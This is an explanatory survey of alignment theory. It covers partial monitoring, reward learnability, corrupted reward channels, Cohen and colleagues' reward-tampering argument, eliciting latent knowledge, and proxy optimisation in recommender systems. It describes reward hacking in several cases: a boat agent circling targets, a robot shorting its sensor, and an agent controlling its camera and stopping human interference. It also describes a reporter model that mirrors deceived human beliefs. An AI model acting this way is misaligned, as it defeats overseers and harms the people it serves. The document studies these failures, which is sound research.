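The method rewards accurate forecasts, though, and an accurate forecaster may still pursue the wrong goal. It also helps little if the evaluator compares the work by how good it looks. On the CUDA task, the assistant that hides its errors would beat the one that logs normally by 4.5 to 3.5, although both know everything about the computer. A rival could help by pointing to an error that the evaluator can then check, but only because the new observation would change the evaluator's belief.

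If the evaluator never sees anything that depends on the outcome, comparing two systems' reports does not help. If one system reports that the drawings are in the drawer and its rival reports that they are in the bin, the evaluator has no reliable rule for choosing between them, as with the vase in the cupboard. Opening the drawer on a few randomly chosen evenings would give the evaluator evidence about which system to trust, as long as neither system could predict which evenings.

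## What theory says when feedback may not reveal the outcome

Checks such as opening a drawer take time, so an evaluator who relies on them has to decide how many to make. Partial monitoring is the branch of learning theory that studies this decision. In each of T rounds, a learner picks an action and an outcome occurs. The learner then incurs a loss, which it never sees, and receives a signal that may depend on both the action and the outcome. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) describes such a game by two tables, a loss matrix L and a feedback matrix H, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome. The learner knows both tables but not the outcomes.

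### Accepting, rejecting and inspecting

Suppose an AI system sends a firm one software repair a day, and a learner has to accept or reject it. The learner incurs a loss of 1 for accepting a bad repair or rejecting a good one, and no loss for a correct choice. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight, such as accepting every repair.

In the easiest version, the firm finds out the next day whether an accepted repair works, but never learns anything about a rejected one. If a fixed share of repairs is bad, the average losses from accepting and rejecting differ by some amount Δ. The firm needs roughly 1/Δ² acceptances to find out which is better. Each adds at most Δ to the loss from the right choice, so finding out adds about 1/Δ in total. If Δ is tiny, choosing wrongly on all T days adds only TΔ. The worst case is a Δ of about 1/√T,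 where both totals are about √T.

Suppose that accepting a repair reveals nothing either, but the firm can pay 0.6 for an inspection that shows whether the repair is good and leads to the right choice. When half of the repairs are bad, a guess costs 0.5 on average, so each inspection costs 0.1 more than guessing. After n inspections, the learner's estimate of the share of bad repairs is off by around 1/√n, and acting on it could cost about that much a day. The total extra cost over T days is roughly 0.1n + T/√n. This is smallest when n is proportional to T^(2/3), and the total then grows at the same rate.

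If nothing reveals the quality of a repair, the earlier argument about two worlds with the same data applies. Here, the repairs are all good in one world and all bad in the other. The learner's expected mistakes in the two worlds add up to T, so in at least one of them it makes at least T/2 mistakes on average.

| What reveals a repair's quality | Growth of worst-case regret | Size for a million repairs, ignoring constants |
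|---|---|---|
| Accepting it | √T | 1,000 |
| Only an inspection costing 0.6 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Nothing | T | 1,000,000 |

Making inspections cheap enough lowers the total cost and also slows the growth of regret. At a price of 0.2, inspecting is the best action whenever between 20% and 80% of repairs are bad. The learner no longer has to take a clearly inferior action to learn something, and regret grows like √T.

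### Local and global observability

The general theory compares neighbouring actions, which are roughly pairs that tie for best under some mix of outcomes. Accepting and rejecting tie when half of the repairs are bad. A game is globally observable if, for every pair of neighbours a and b, some function f turns signals into the difference between their losses:

Σ f(c, H(c,x)) = L(a,x) − L(b,x) for every outcome x,

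where the sum runs over all actions c. The game is locally observable if f can do this using only the signals from a and b.

For the repairs, accepting costs 1 less than rejecting when the repair is good and 1 more when it is bad. If accepting reveals the quality, f can be −1 for an accepted repair that works, 1 for an accepted repair that fails, and 0 otherwise, so the game is locally observable. If only the inspection, which costs 0.6, reveals the quality, f has to use the inspector's findings, so the game is globally but not locally observable. If nothing reveals the quality, the left-hand side is the same for good and bad repairs, so it cannot equal −1 for good repairs and 1 for bad ones.

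These conditions determine how fast regret grows. According to *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018), worst-case regret is zero if there are no neighbours, because one action is then best whatever the outcome. Otherwise it grows like √T in locally observable games (up to logarithmic factors), like T^(2/3) in games that are only globally observable, and linearly in all other games. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

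Piccolboni and Schindelhauer proved the linear case in 2001, and Bartók and colleagues gave a nearly complete classification in 2014. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) notes that the 2014 classification omitted games with degenerate or duplicate actions. Inspecting at a price of exactly 0.5 is a degenerate action, because it ties with accepting and rejecting when half of the repairs are bad and is worse than one of them otherwise. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) gives a definition for these games that also lets f use any action whose losses are a weighted average of those of a and b. The firm's game is therefore locally observable at a price of 0.5, but not at 0.51. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) shows that the lower bounds of √T, T^(2/3) and T also hold in games whose losses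 are linear in an unknown quantity that need not vary at random.

### Learning what counts as good

The firm knew what a bad repair would cost, but when nobody can write down the loss table, the learner must work out from examples what counts as good. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) determined exactly when a system that picks one response from several candidates can do this.

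In their model, an existing language model produces k responses to each prompt. Each response is either good or bad, with at least a probability γ of being good. Someone labels all k responses to each of m training prompts. The learner then has to pick a good response from k new responses to a new prompt. The learner's only prior information about the true reward function is that it belongs to some class R. The class is learnable if, for any desired reliability, some finite k and m are enough regardless of which reward function in R is the true one and which prompts and language model produce the data.

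R is learnable if and only if a number that Hanneke and colleagues call its alignment dimension is finite. Take d pairs of responses, where each pair answers some prompt. There are 2ᵈ ways to choose one response from each pair. Suppose that for every one of these choices, some reward function in R accepts all the chosen responses and rejects all the others. Then the labels on some of the pairs don't help predict the labels on the rest. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists.

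The proof for infinite dimension is similar to the argument about the vase in the cupboard. However many labels the learner has, there is a set of pairs so large that the new candidates probably come from pairs it has never seen, and then its pick is no better than a coin toss.

If the alignment dimension is finite, the learner can train a comparator to recognise the good response in a mixed pair (one good, one bad), then hold a tournament among the candidates. If the comparator is right about every mixed pair and B of the candidates are bad, each good response wins at least B comparisons and each bad one wins at most B − 1. For γ = 20% and a 5% chance of a bad pick, 19 candidates are enough. The number of training prompts sufficient for this grows roughly in proportion to the alignment dimension.

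Picking a good response can be much easier than learning the reward function. Suppose an assistant can either ask for confirmation, which is always acceptable, or act at once, which is acceptable for some requests and not others, with no pattern. No finite set of labels reveals the whole reward function, but the alignment dimension is 0, so the assistant needs no labels to choose well. It asks for confirmation whenever that is a candidate. If acting at once is the only candidate, it must be acceptable, assuming at least one candidate is.

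The usual procedure of fitting a reward function and then picking the response it rates highest can fail on learnable classes. In one of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, the responses to each prompt have a fixed order, and all those up to an unknown cutoff are good. A learner that decides which responses are good before it sees the candidates will often misjudge two responses on either side of the cutoff, but one that waits can always pick the earliest candidate, which is good if any of them are. A learner could instead accept only the responses that all the remaining reward functions accept. This works in that example, but in another learnable class it rules out every response.

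These results assume that every training response has a label, that every label is correct, and that the true reward function is in R. These assumptions fit automatic checks, such as running a program against a reliable set of tests, better than they fit human opinion. Hanneke and colleagues leave open the case in which people only compare two responses, and their theorem doesn't cover an evaluator who mislabels responses because a log doesn't show the failures.

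### When the reward signal is wrong

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop the assumption that the signal is correct. They give each state a true reward R(s) and a corruption function Cₛ, so that the agent observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s)).

One of their examples is a boat-racing program that OpenAI researchers trained. It scored highly by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. In another example, a household robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which produces the highest possible reading.

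The robot cannot tell from the reading alone that the shower is the problem. Suppose it spends 100 steps in the shower, the kitchen or both, and that two worlds would give it the same readings.

| | Shower | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 1 | 0.7 |
| True reward if the shower reading is wrong | 0 | 0.7 |
| True reward if the kitchen reading is wrong | 1 | 0.3 |

Whatever the robot does, its true returns in the two worlds add up to 100. The best possible returns are 70 and 100, so its regrets add up to 70, and at least one is 35 or more. The worlds are mirror images, since each true reward in one is 1 minus the true reward in the other. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every world has such a mirror image. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove their no-free-lunch theorem, which gives the lower bound of half the worst possible regret that Armstrong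 and Mindermann cite.

Limiting the number of corrupt states doesn't solve the problem. Suppose designers know that at most two of ten risky states are corrupt, that the robot can go to any state and stay there, and that most states have fairly high true rewards. The state with the highest reading may still have a true reward of only 0.1, while the state with the lowest reading has a true reward of 1. A robot that pursues high readings would lose 0.9 per step. A Bayesian robot that uses the readings only as evidence about the true rewards can lose just as much, because nothing it observes indicates which states are corrupt. Under almost any prior, it comes to prefer some state, and that state is the worst one in one of the possible worlds.

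### Feedback from somewhere else

In these examples, the robot learns about a state only by being in it, so a fault in the shower corrupts the reading that could reveal the fault. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which a robot in one state can receive a reading about another.

A shower that interferes with the sensor corrupts the readings the robot takes in the shower, but not the readings about the shower that it takes elsewhere. If at most q states are corrupt, the robot can identify a state's true reward when it has readings about that state from more than 2q states, because most of those readings will be correct. For q = 1, three states are enough, so if the shower's reward reads as 1 in the shower but 0 in the hall and the kitchen, its true reward is 0. One reading is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have made safe from corruption. Everitt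 and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a robot that can reach every state can learn the whole reward function in finite expected time. They also prove that the average regret of a suitable Bayesian agent then goes to zero.

Several ways of learning values supply decoupled feedback. When a supervisor turns left, the robot can learn something about the places to the left and right. A story describes events far from where the robot hears it, and a person can carefully evaluate a situation that the robot isn't in.

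But the majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the robot is when it asks, not on the state it asks about. If the owner wrongly believes that the vase behind the sofa is intact, the robot will get the same wrong answer from the hall, the kitchen and the garden. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic human errors probably need other assumptions. Without any limit on corruption, the no-free-lunch theorem applies to decoupled feedback too, because the robot can't distinguish feedback that is consistently wrong from feedback that is correct.

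A designer who can't obtain decoupled feedback may still reduce the damage by having the robot choose at random among many states with high readings instead of choosing the state with the highest. If 100 states have high enough readings and at most 10 of them are corrupt, the robot picks a corrupt one at most 10% of the time. Everitt and colleagues find that this approach, called quantilisation, can be more robust than choosing the highest reading when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

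### Reward for the world or for the reading

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent should care about the true reward, not the observed reward. In contrast, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an agent that has to work out from its observations what its reward depends on. It argues that such an agent can never separate a message about its goal from what the message refers to.

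Cohen explains the argument with a magic box in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and an agent receives it as reward. Even with this perfect measure, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Either its reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera records.

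The agent could test these hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, which would refute the hypothesis that reward is the number on the box. No similar test could refute the hypothesis that reward is the number in the camera image, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. An agent trying to maximize reward would then have reason to control what the camera records and to stop people from interfering.

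The test is worthwhile only if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 10%, normally earns 0.6 per step, and could earn 1 per step by holding up a paper if that hypothesis is right. With 10,000 steps left, the expected gain from learning the answer is 0.1 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 400, far more than the 0.6 it would lose by spending one step on the test. With five steps left, the expected gain is 0.2, which is less than 0.6, so the agent should keep working.

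In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the conclusion and describes cases in which some of them fail.

| Assumption about the agent | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed set of habits can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this |
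| It does not dismiss the camera hypothesis from the start | A chess program, for which winning the game is a far simpler explanation than a computer on planet Earth |
| It can test the hypotheses cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its actions allow some way of gaining lasting control over its reward | An agent with very few possible actions |
| It would defeat people who tried to stop it | An agent not much more capable than people |

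The ambiguity follows from the camera set-up. But the last two assumptions concern what the agent could achieve in a world with people in it, and no theorem about data supports them. They matter most for Cohen and colleagues' conclusion, in an article for The Decoder, that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

One remedy is to show the agent examples of tampering during training and label them as wrong. For example, an engineer could hold papers in front of the camera and press a button meaning that the current reward doesn't count. But the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which also fits the data. Cohen suggests that adding many such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, though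 he presents this as a question for research.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a deeper objection. On this view, training uses reward to select among policies, much as a breeder selects among dogs. The breeder may pick the best-performing dog in every generation without any dog learning that there was a competition. Likewise, a trained system may do what earned reward without representing reward at all.

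Cohen replies that an agent able to master a series of unfamiliar video games must work out its goal in each one. It must therefore treat some observations, such as the score, as evidence about that goal, and it could tamper with those observations. He also doubts that a system could obtain far more reward than any person without aiming for it. He describes a program that aims only to win at chess as one convinced that its reward comes from winning, and he thinks this takes an enormous built-in bias towards that explanation. His reply is strongest for agents that keep learning their goals from a score while in use. It is weaker for a system that receives no reward signal after training, because its goals could be habits left over from training.

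Cohen and colleagues discuss short planning horizons, imitating people, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to avoid the problem, but have concerns about all of them.

### Values about things nobody observes

The magic box displayed a number for how good the world was, but people's judgements depend on what they happen to see. Suppose a widow pays a firm to lay flowers every year on her husband's grave, in a country she will never visit again, and the firm sends her a photograph each time. She wants there to be flowers on the grave, but a reused photograph would satisfy her just as well as a new one. She has a clear preference about an outcome that she has no way to check.

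John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) concerns preferences of this kind. He imagines an AI that learns what he wants by asking him to rank pictures of possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. He would much prefer the world without it, but he probably wouldn't notice the difference in the pictures, so he would rank the two about equally. An AI that optimises such rankings optimises people's estimates of their values, as *the pointers problem distilled* puts it, and suffering that nobody can see does not lower those estimates.

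Lang and colleagues use a belief matrix to correct for this gap between apparent and true returns, but Wentworth's problem arises at an earlier stage. The facts a person cares about are often latent variables in her model of the world, so she infers them and never observes them directly. The AI's model may divide up the world differently and contain nothing that corresponds to them.

Some of these variables may not correspond to anything real, as when a man wants to please his grandfather's ghost. A person may never have tried to estimate other variables, because none of her decisions seemed to affect them. Her choices then contain no information about how much these variables matter to her, though an AI with wider powers might affect them greatly.

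One proposed solution combines the person's values with the AI's better knowledge of the facts by finding the quantities in the AI's model that match the ones she cares about. This may often be possible if accurate models of the same world tend to develop the same concepts. A system could raise an error when it finds no match, as with the ghost. Lang and Forré assume a linear translation between a model's features and an evaluator's, which is a mathematically convenient special case of this matching.

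Another proposal is for the AI to use the person's own prior beliefs as well as her values, and to update those beliefs on everything it observes. She would then have reason to trust plans whose premises she could not check. However, many people's beliefs are badly wrong. The AI would therefore need the beliefs people would endorse after reflection, and nobody knows how to specify those.

Translation is still necessary even when a language model can understand a request for flowers on a grave, because the model may not have been trained to fulfil it. If training rewards customer satisfaction, the model may correctly distinguish flowers from a photograph of flowers and still produce the photograph.

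### Getting a system to report what it has worked out

In that case, the system already contains the missing fact. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to extract it. They consider a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. To predict the recordings correctly, the model may have to represent the tampering internally, even though people watching the recordings would see nothing wrong.

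Suppose engineers use cases that people have labelled to train a reporter, a second model that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether a vase is intact. Researchers call the reporter a direct translator if it truthfully translates the predictor's internal representation, and a human simulator if it instead answers with its prediction of what a person watching the footage would believe.

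| Case | Footage shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet evening | Intact vase | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| Visible accident | Pieces on the floor | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Accident with an old photograph taped over the lens | Intact vase | Broken | Intact | Intact |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two rows, both reporters fit the labels perfectly. If the data also contain cases like the last row, labeled as a deceived person would label them, the human simulator fits better.

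People could label more carefully by adding cameras, spending longer on each case or using other AI systems as assistants. They would then discover the photograph and label the vase as broken, which would expose a simulator of a casual viewer. A simulator of a careful viewer with several cameras would still go undetected, because it would fail only on tampering that also defeats those precautions. Researchers have since built measurement-tampering benchmarks to test methods on cases like this.

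Preferring the simpler reporter might help if translating a single fact takes a shorter program than simulating a person. But the predictor might represent the room in terms so unlike ours that finding the vase takes a long program. If the predictor must also predict how people behave on camera, it may already contain a good model of human belief that a simulator could reuse. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards, the simplest account that fits the data may be wrong. Preferring the faster reporter has a similar weakness, because a detailed translation could take longer to compute than a rough human judgement.

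Engineers could also penalise a reporter for relying on the part of the predictor that produces the footage, since a human simulator depends on what the footage shows. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by reconstructing the footage from the predictor's earlier calculations. Checking that answers to different questions are consistent would not rule out a simulator either, because a person fooled by the photograph would have consistent beliefs about an intact vase, and a simulator could report all of them.

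Another idea is to select reporters whose answers help a second AI system predict or control what happens, on the grounds that the truth is more useful than a mistaken belief. But a reporter could pass this test by hiding the useful information in its choice of words, while its answers still stated what a person would believe.

These counterexamples come from a demanding form of red teaming used at the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report. To rule out a method, it is enough to describe one plausible case where it would fail. A method that fails on a contrived predictor might still work on the predictors that people actually build. No one has proved that the problem is unsolvable, either. Although the labels cannot separate the two reporters, engineers can inspect and alter the predictor's internals, which gives them evidence that an observer of human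 choices lacks.

A partial solution could still be valuable. Christiano argues, in a talk abstract that Gerlach posted in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, that recovering what a model knows in straightforward cases would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely. In these cases, such as a vase behind a taped-over lens, there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person. The man's hope of pleasing his grandfather's ghost would not qualify, since no fact inside the predictor would determine whether he had succeeded.

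## Models in which only part of what people value is measured

A reading can cover only part of what people want even when it is accurate, with no corrupted sensor or photograph taped over the lens to make it false. Employers know this problem well, because anyone who pays for results has to choose which ones to count.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) presents a model that could explain why employers pay fixed wages even when output can be measured well and objectively and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. In the paper's example of a teacher, test scores are easy to measure, but creative problem solving isn't.

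Suppose a teacher works 40 hours a week and finds test drills and creative work equally tiring. Her pupils need both, so let their benefit be the hours spent on one multiplied by the hours spent on the other. On a fixed salary she has no reason to favour either task. If the school asks her to split her time evenly, she will, and the benefit will be 20 × 20 = 400. If the school adds a bonus for test scores, however small, an hour of drills pays better than an hour of creative work. She moves all 40 hours to drills, and the benefit falls to zero. A larger bonus might persuade her to work 50 hours, but the benefit would still be zero. The school therefore does best to offer no bonus, even though the scores are accurate. A teacher who enjoyed creative work for its own sake would not abandon it for a modest bonus, so the school could offer her one.

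*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this result to reward functions. Fetching coffee, which a designer may think of as one task, is really two: fetching the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room. For a self-driving car, a fast and legal trip is fairly easy to reward, but making room for other drivers is hard to reward. A designer may therefore have to reward speed less than they could, so that a weak and unreliable reward for cooperation still has some effect.

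### From contracts to reward functions

The ideal contract in economic theory is complete, meaning that it states what a worker will receive for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have long regarded such contracts as impossible in practice, because nobody can foresee every situation, writing everything down costs too much, and courts can't enforce terms about things they can't verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar gaps in reward functions, because designers overlook possibilities or decide that covering them isn't worth the work, and because known learning methods can't implement some rewards. They conclude that wrong reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need the right reward for every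 possible pair of prompt and response.

Economists sometimes suggest selling the firm to the worker, who then bears all the consequences of her decisions. For software that tags photographs on a social network, the equivalent would be a reward that also depended on the size of the network, advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity. An offensive tag would probably make all of these worse. But such a reward only adds to the list of measured quantities, and users may care about things that never affect the company.

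People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill in the gaps. Suppose someone agrees to carry boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because she expects that if she broke it, she would lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. A robot whose reward depends only on boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let AI systems draw on norms from outside their reward functions, as the worker does. A general rule against disturbing anything wouldn't be enough, because the boxes may contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, and the vase may also be sacred to those patients.

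### What happens to the attributes left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens to things people value when a robot optimises an objective that omits them. In the model, a state s of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. The robot then changes the world gradually, moving the proxy towards its maximum, or raising it indefinitely if it has no maximum.

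If the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Whether this harms the person depends on what the minimum is like. Suppose a video service wants its users to have both enjoyment, a, and well-being, b, and no ranking of videos can achieve scores that add up to more than 10. Let the true utility be

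U = 100 − 2^(6−a) − 2^(6−b),

so that the harm from a shortage of either one doubles with every point lost. The service can measure enjoyment but not well-being, and it optimises enjoyment alone. Before it starts, a is 2 and b is 8.

| Enjoyment (measured) | Well-being (not measured) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 83.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 95 |
| 5 | 5 | 96 |
| 6 | 4 | 95 |
| 8 | 2 | 83.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 35.9 |
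| 12 | −2 | −156 |

Users gain at first because they start with little enjoyment and plenty of well-being. Utility peaks when the two scores are equal and is back to its starting level by the time enjoyment reaches 8.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition for losses of this kind to grow without limit. For every level u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or bad. If this holds, a robot that optimises any incomplete proxy, by any method, will eventually push utility below any given level, provided that some unlisted attribute has a low enough minimum. If the condition fails, a robot could optimise at least one incomplete proxy without such a loss.

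The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Every pair of attributes, when used as the proxy, eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

### When the loss does not follow

A high enough minimum prevents the loss. If well-being could never fall below 3, the video service would end with enjoyment at 7 and a utility of 91.5, higher than at the start.

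The result also depends on enjoyment and well-being competing for resources. If enjoyment could reach 7 and well-being 8 independently, lowering well-being would not free any resources for raising enjoyment. The optimiser would have no incentive either to reduce well-being or to protect it.

An optimiser that stops early may do no harm. In the example, users are better off than at the start as long as enjoyment stays below 8. But the service can't tell from the enjoyment score when to stop, because the score rises as steadily after the peak as before it.

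Diminishing gains contribute to the loss, because users benefit less and less from added enjoyment while the optimiser has no less reason to keep adding it. If utility were 2a + b, every point moved from well-being to enjoyment would benefit users by 1, however many had already moved, and the service could continue indefinitely without harming them. In the table, the last points of enjoyment are worth almost nothing to users, while each lost point of well-being harms them more than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that diminishing gains are enough to satisfy their condition if utility and resource use are each sums across attributes and the resources needed to raise an attribute further never fall close to zero.

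### Fixing or revising the proxy

If the robot has to keep every unlisted attribute at its current level, any increase in a suitably chosen proxy is a true gain. In the example this requirement is safe but useless, because well-being stays at 8 and enjoyment can't rise above 2. It is also hard to make a robot preserve things that nobody has listed.

Alternatively, a person can inspect the world at regular intervals and then revise the proxy or switch the robot off. But a wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in enjoyment before the first inspection, so the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which never gives up more of an unlisted attribute than it needs to. If the designer then lists the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, small enough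 changes are certain to be improvements.

At the start, a little extra enjoyment is worth 64 times as much to users as the same amount of well-being, so the video service has the right proxy. A designer who inspects the results after every point of enjoyment gained can stop when utility peaks at 96. If the system gains seven points of enjoyment between inspections, she will find utility at 67.9, already below its starting value.

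Combining the two remedies can work even better when there are many attributes. At each inspection, the designer lists the attributes that matter most and least at that moment, and the robot holds the others constant. Repeating this leads to the best possible state. However, these remedies assume that the designer knows how much each attribute currently matters to people, including attributes that no instrument measures, and that the robot doesn't obstruct the inspections.

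### An anchor for hidden value

A designer who can't measure value directly may still be able to infer it from behaviour. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat whether a user values an item as a hidden variable, and estimate its probability from everything the user did with the item. To do this, they need one behaviour whose relation to value they already know, which they call an anchor. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

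In an example with invented numbers, users click on 10% of the notifications that Twitter sends at random and 25% of those that an algorithm selects. Milli and colleagues assume that users value none of the random notifications and half of the selected ones. Users must then click on 10% of the notifications they don't value and 40% of those they do, since the two rates average 25%. So users valued 80% of the selected notifications they clicked on.

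Suppose that users press "See less often" after 1% of those clicks. All of these presses follow the 20% of clicks that they didn't value, so the rate among those clicks is 5%. If users who go on to watch an attached video press the button 0.25% of the time, then 0.25/5, or 5%, of those notifications had no value to them. So when a user watches the video, there is a 95% probability that they valued the notification.

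The anchor has to meet three conditions for this to work:

1. Whatever else a user has done, the chance of pressing the button must depend on whether they value the item. Otherwise the presses carry no information about value.
2. Pressing it must not affect any other recorded behaviour. This is reasonable for a button that people usually press last.
3. A press must indicate the same probability of value whatever the user did beforehand. A button that people never press on something they value meets this condition automatically.

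The designer also has to know which other behaviours affect the anchor directly. If people rarely return to the page with the button after watching a video, they will seldom press it even when they disliked the video, and the calculation will wrongly count the lack of presses as approval.

Milli and colleagues ran into a problem of this kind when they fitted their model to three days of notifications data from millions of Twitter users. People can press "See less often" without opening a notification, so one version of the model assumed that clicking or opening had no direct effect on pressing it. But people pressed it more often after looking at the tweet, probably because they needed to know what it was about.

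| Behaviour | Probability of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |

The model starts from a probability of 50%, so without the link, a click counted as evidence against value. With the link, the order of the behaviours also looked sensible. But the researchers added it because the earlier results looked wrong, so the plausible results are weak evidence that the model measures value. They recommend other tests, such as comparing the model's estimates with surveys and checking whether users complain or leave when the platform optimises for the measure. Higher engagement would not be a useful test, because the measure is supposed to differ from engagement.

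The comparison of random and selected notifications is another weak point. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. An anchor can also be misleading, and Milli and colleagues decided against using favourites as an anchor because people also favourite tweets to save them for later or to end a conversation.

### Impulses and considered preferences

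People may keep clicking on something they would like to see less often. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could refill the bowl, but the guest may want it moved to the other end of the room.

In their model, a user looks at one item after another. Each item is worth v on average while she is still interested, and costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she remains interested with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of triggering an impulse to look at the next one, whether she wants to or not. A session therefore consists of a stretch she wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a stretch she doesn't, which lasts p/(1 − p). Her expected utility is

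(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She knows roughly what a session will be worth, and she stays away if the result is negative.

Suppose v is 4, W is 1 and q is 0.8. Without impulses, she looks at five items on average and gains 15. If the platform finds content with a p of 0.8, she looks at nine items and gains 11. At a p of about 0.94, she looks at 20 items and gains nothing. If p rises further, she quits, but until then a platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement.

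More detailed data on session lengths would not necessarily help. Swapping p and q in this model leaves the whole distribution of session lengths the same, so the following two feeds would look identical.

| | Chance of staying interested (q) | Chance of an impulse (p) | Average session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 14 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 2 |

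Asking users how they felt about a session could distinguish the two feeds. If their answers are accurate on average, a ten-item session would score 23.7 on feed A and 0.3 on feed B. On feed B, three-item sessions would score highest and sessions of 11 or more items would score below zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever impulses tend to outlast interest (p > q), utility eventually falls as sessions get longer. They suggest using surveys to identify the kinds of content for which engagement is a good guide to utility, because platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks.

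Engagement is a good guide to user utility if no content triggers strong impulses and all content is about equally valuable. It can fail even without impulses, as when someone watches a long series of instructional videos although one short video would have solved her problem. Eliminating impulses is not always best either, because content that triggers them may also be more enjoyable. If v were 4 + p in the example, the user's utility would be highest, at 16.5, when p is 0.55. Engagement would be highest when p is 0.95, where her utility is zero. As with the video service, increasing the measured quantity helps users at first and then harms them.

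Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user's considered preferences as her real ones. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, but it won't fit every user. For example, someone may plan to study for the evening, watch comedy instead, and rightly think afterwards that she needed the rest.

### The objection that values are not preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that even considered preferences are the wrong thing to look for, because preferences mix values with everything else that affects choices, including addiction, passing fads and social pressure. Someone who ranks her career above her relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure from her family, and her ranking doesn't show which. Economists have tried to correct for this by leaving out choices that people make when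 addicted or badly informed. But deciding which choices to leave out requires a judgement about what is good for people, and that judgement isn't contained in the preferences themselves.

Preferences also omit reasons. Two groups that rank free speech and content moderation in opposite orders may have arguments about truth, democracy and dignity that could change each other's minds, but the rankings make their disagreement look like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which would separate values from other influences and record how those values support one another. They don't think a written list of principles is enough, because plain text has no agreed structure for reasoning about new cases. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

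*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The review includes only papers that cite at least one of four influential works, most of which are about training on human feedback, so its sample probably contains a larger share of work on preferences than the field as a whole.

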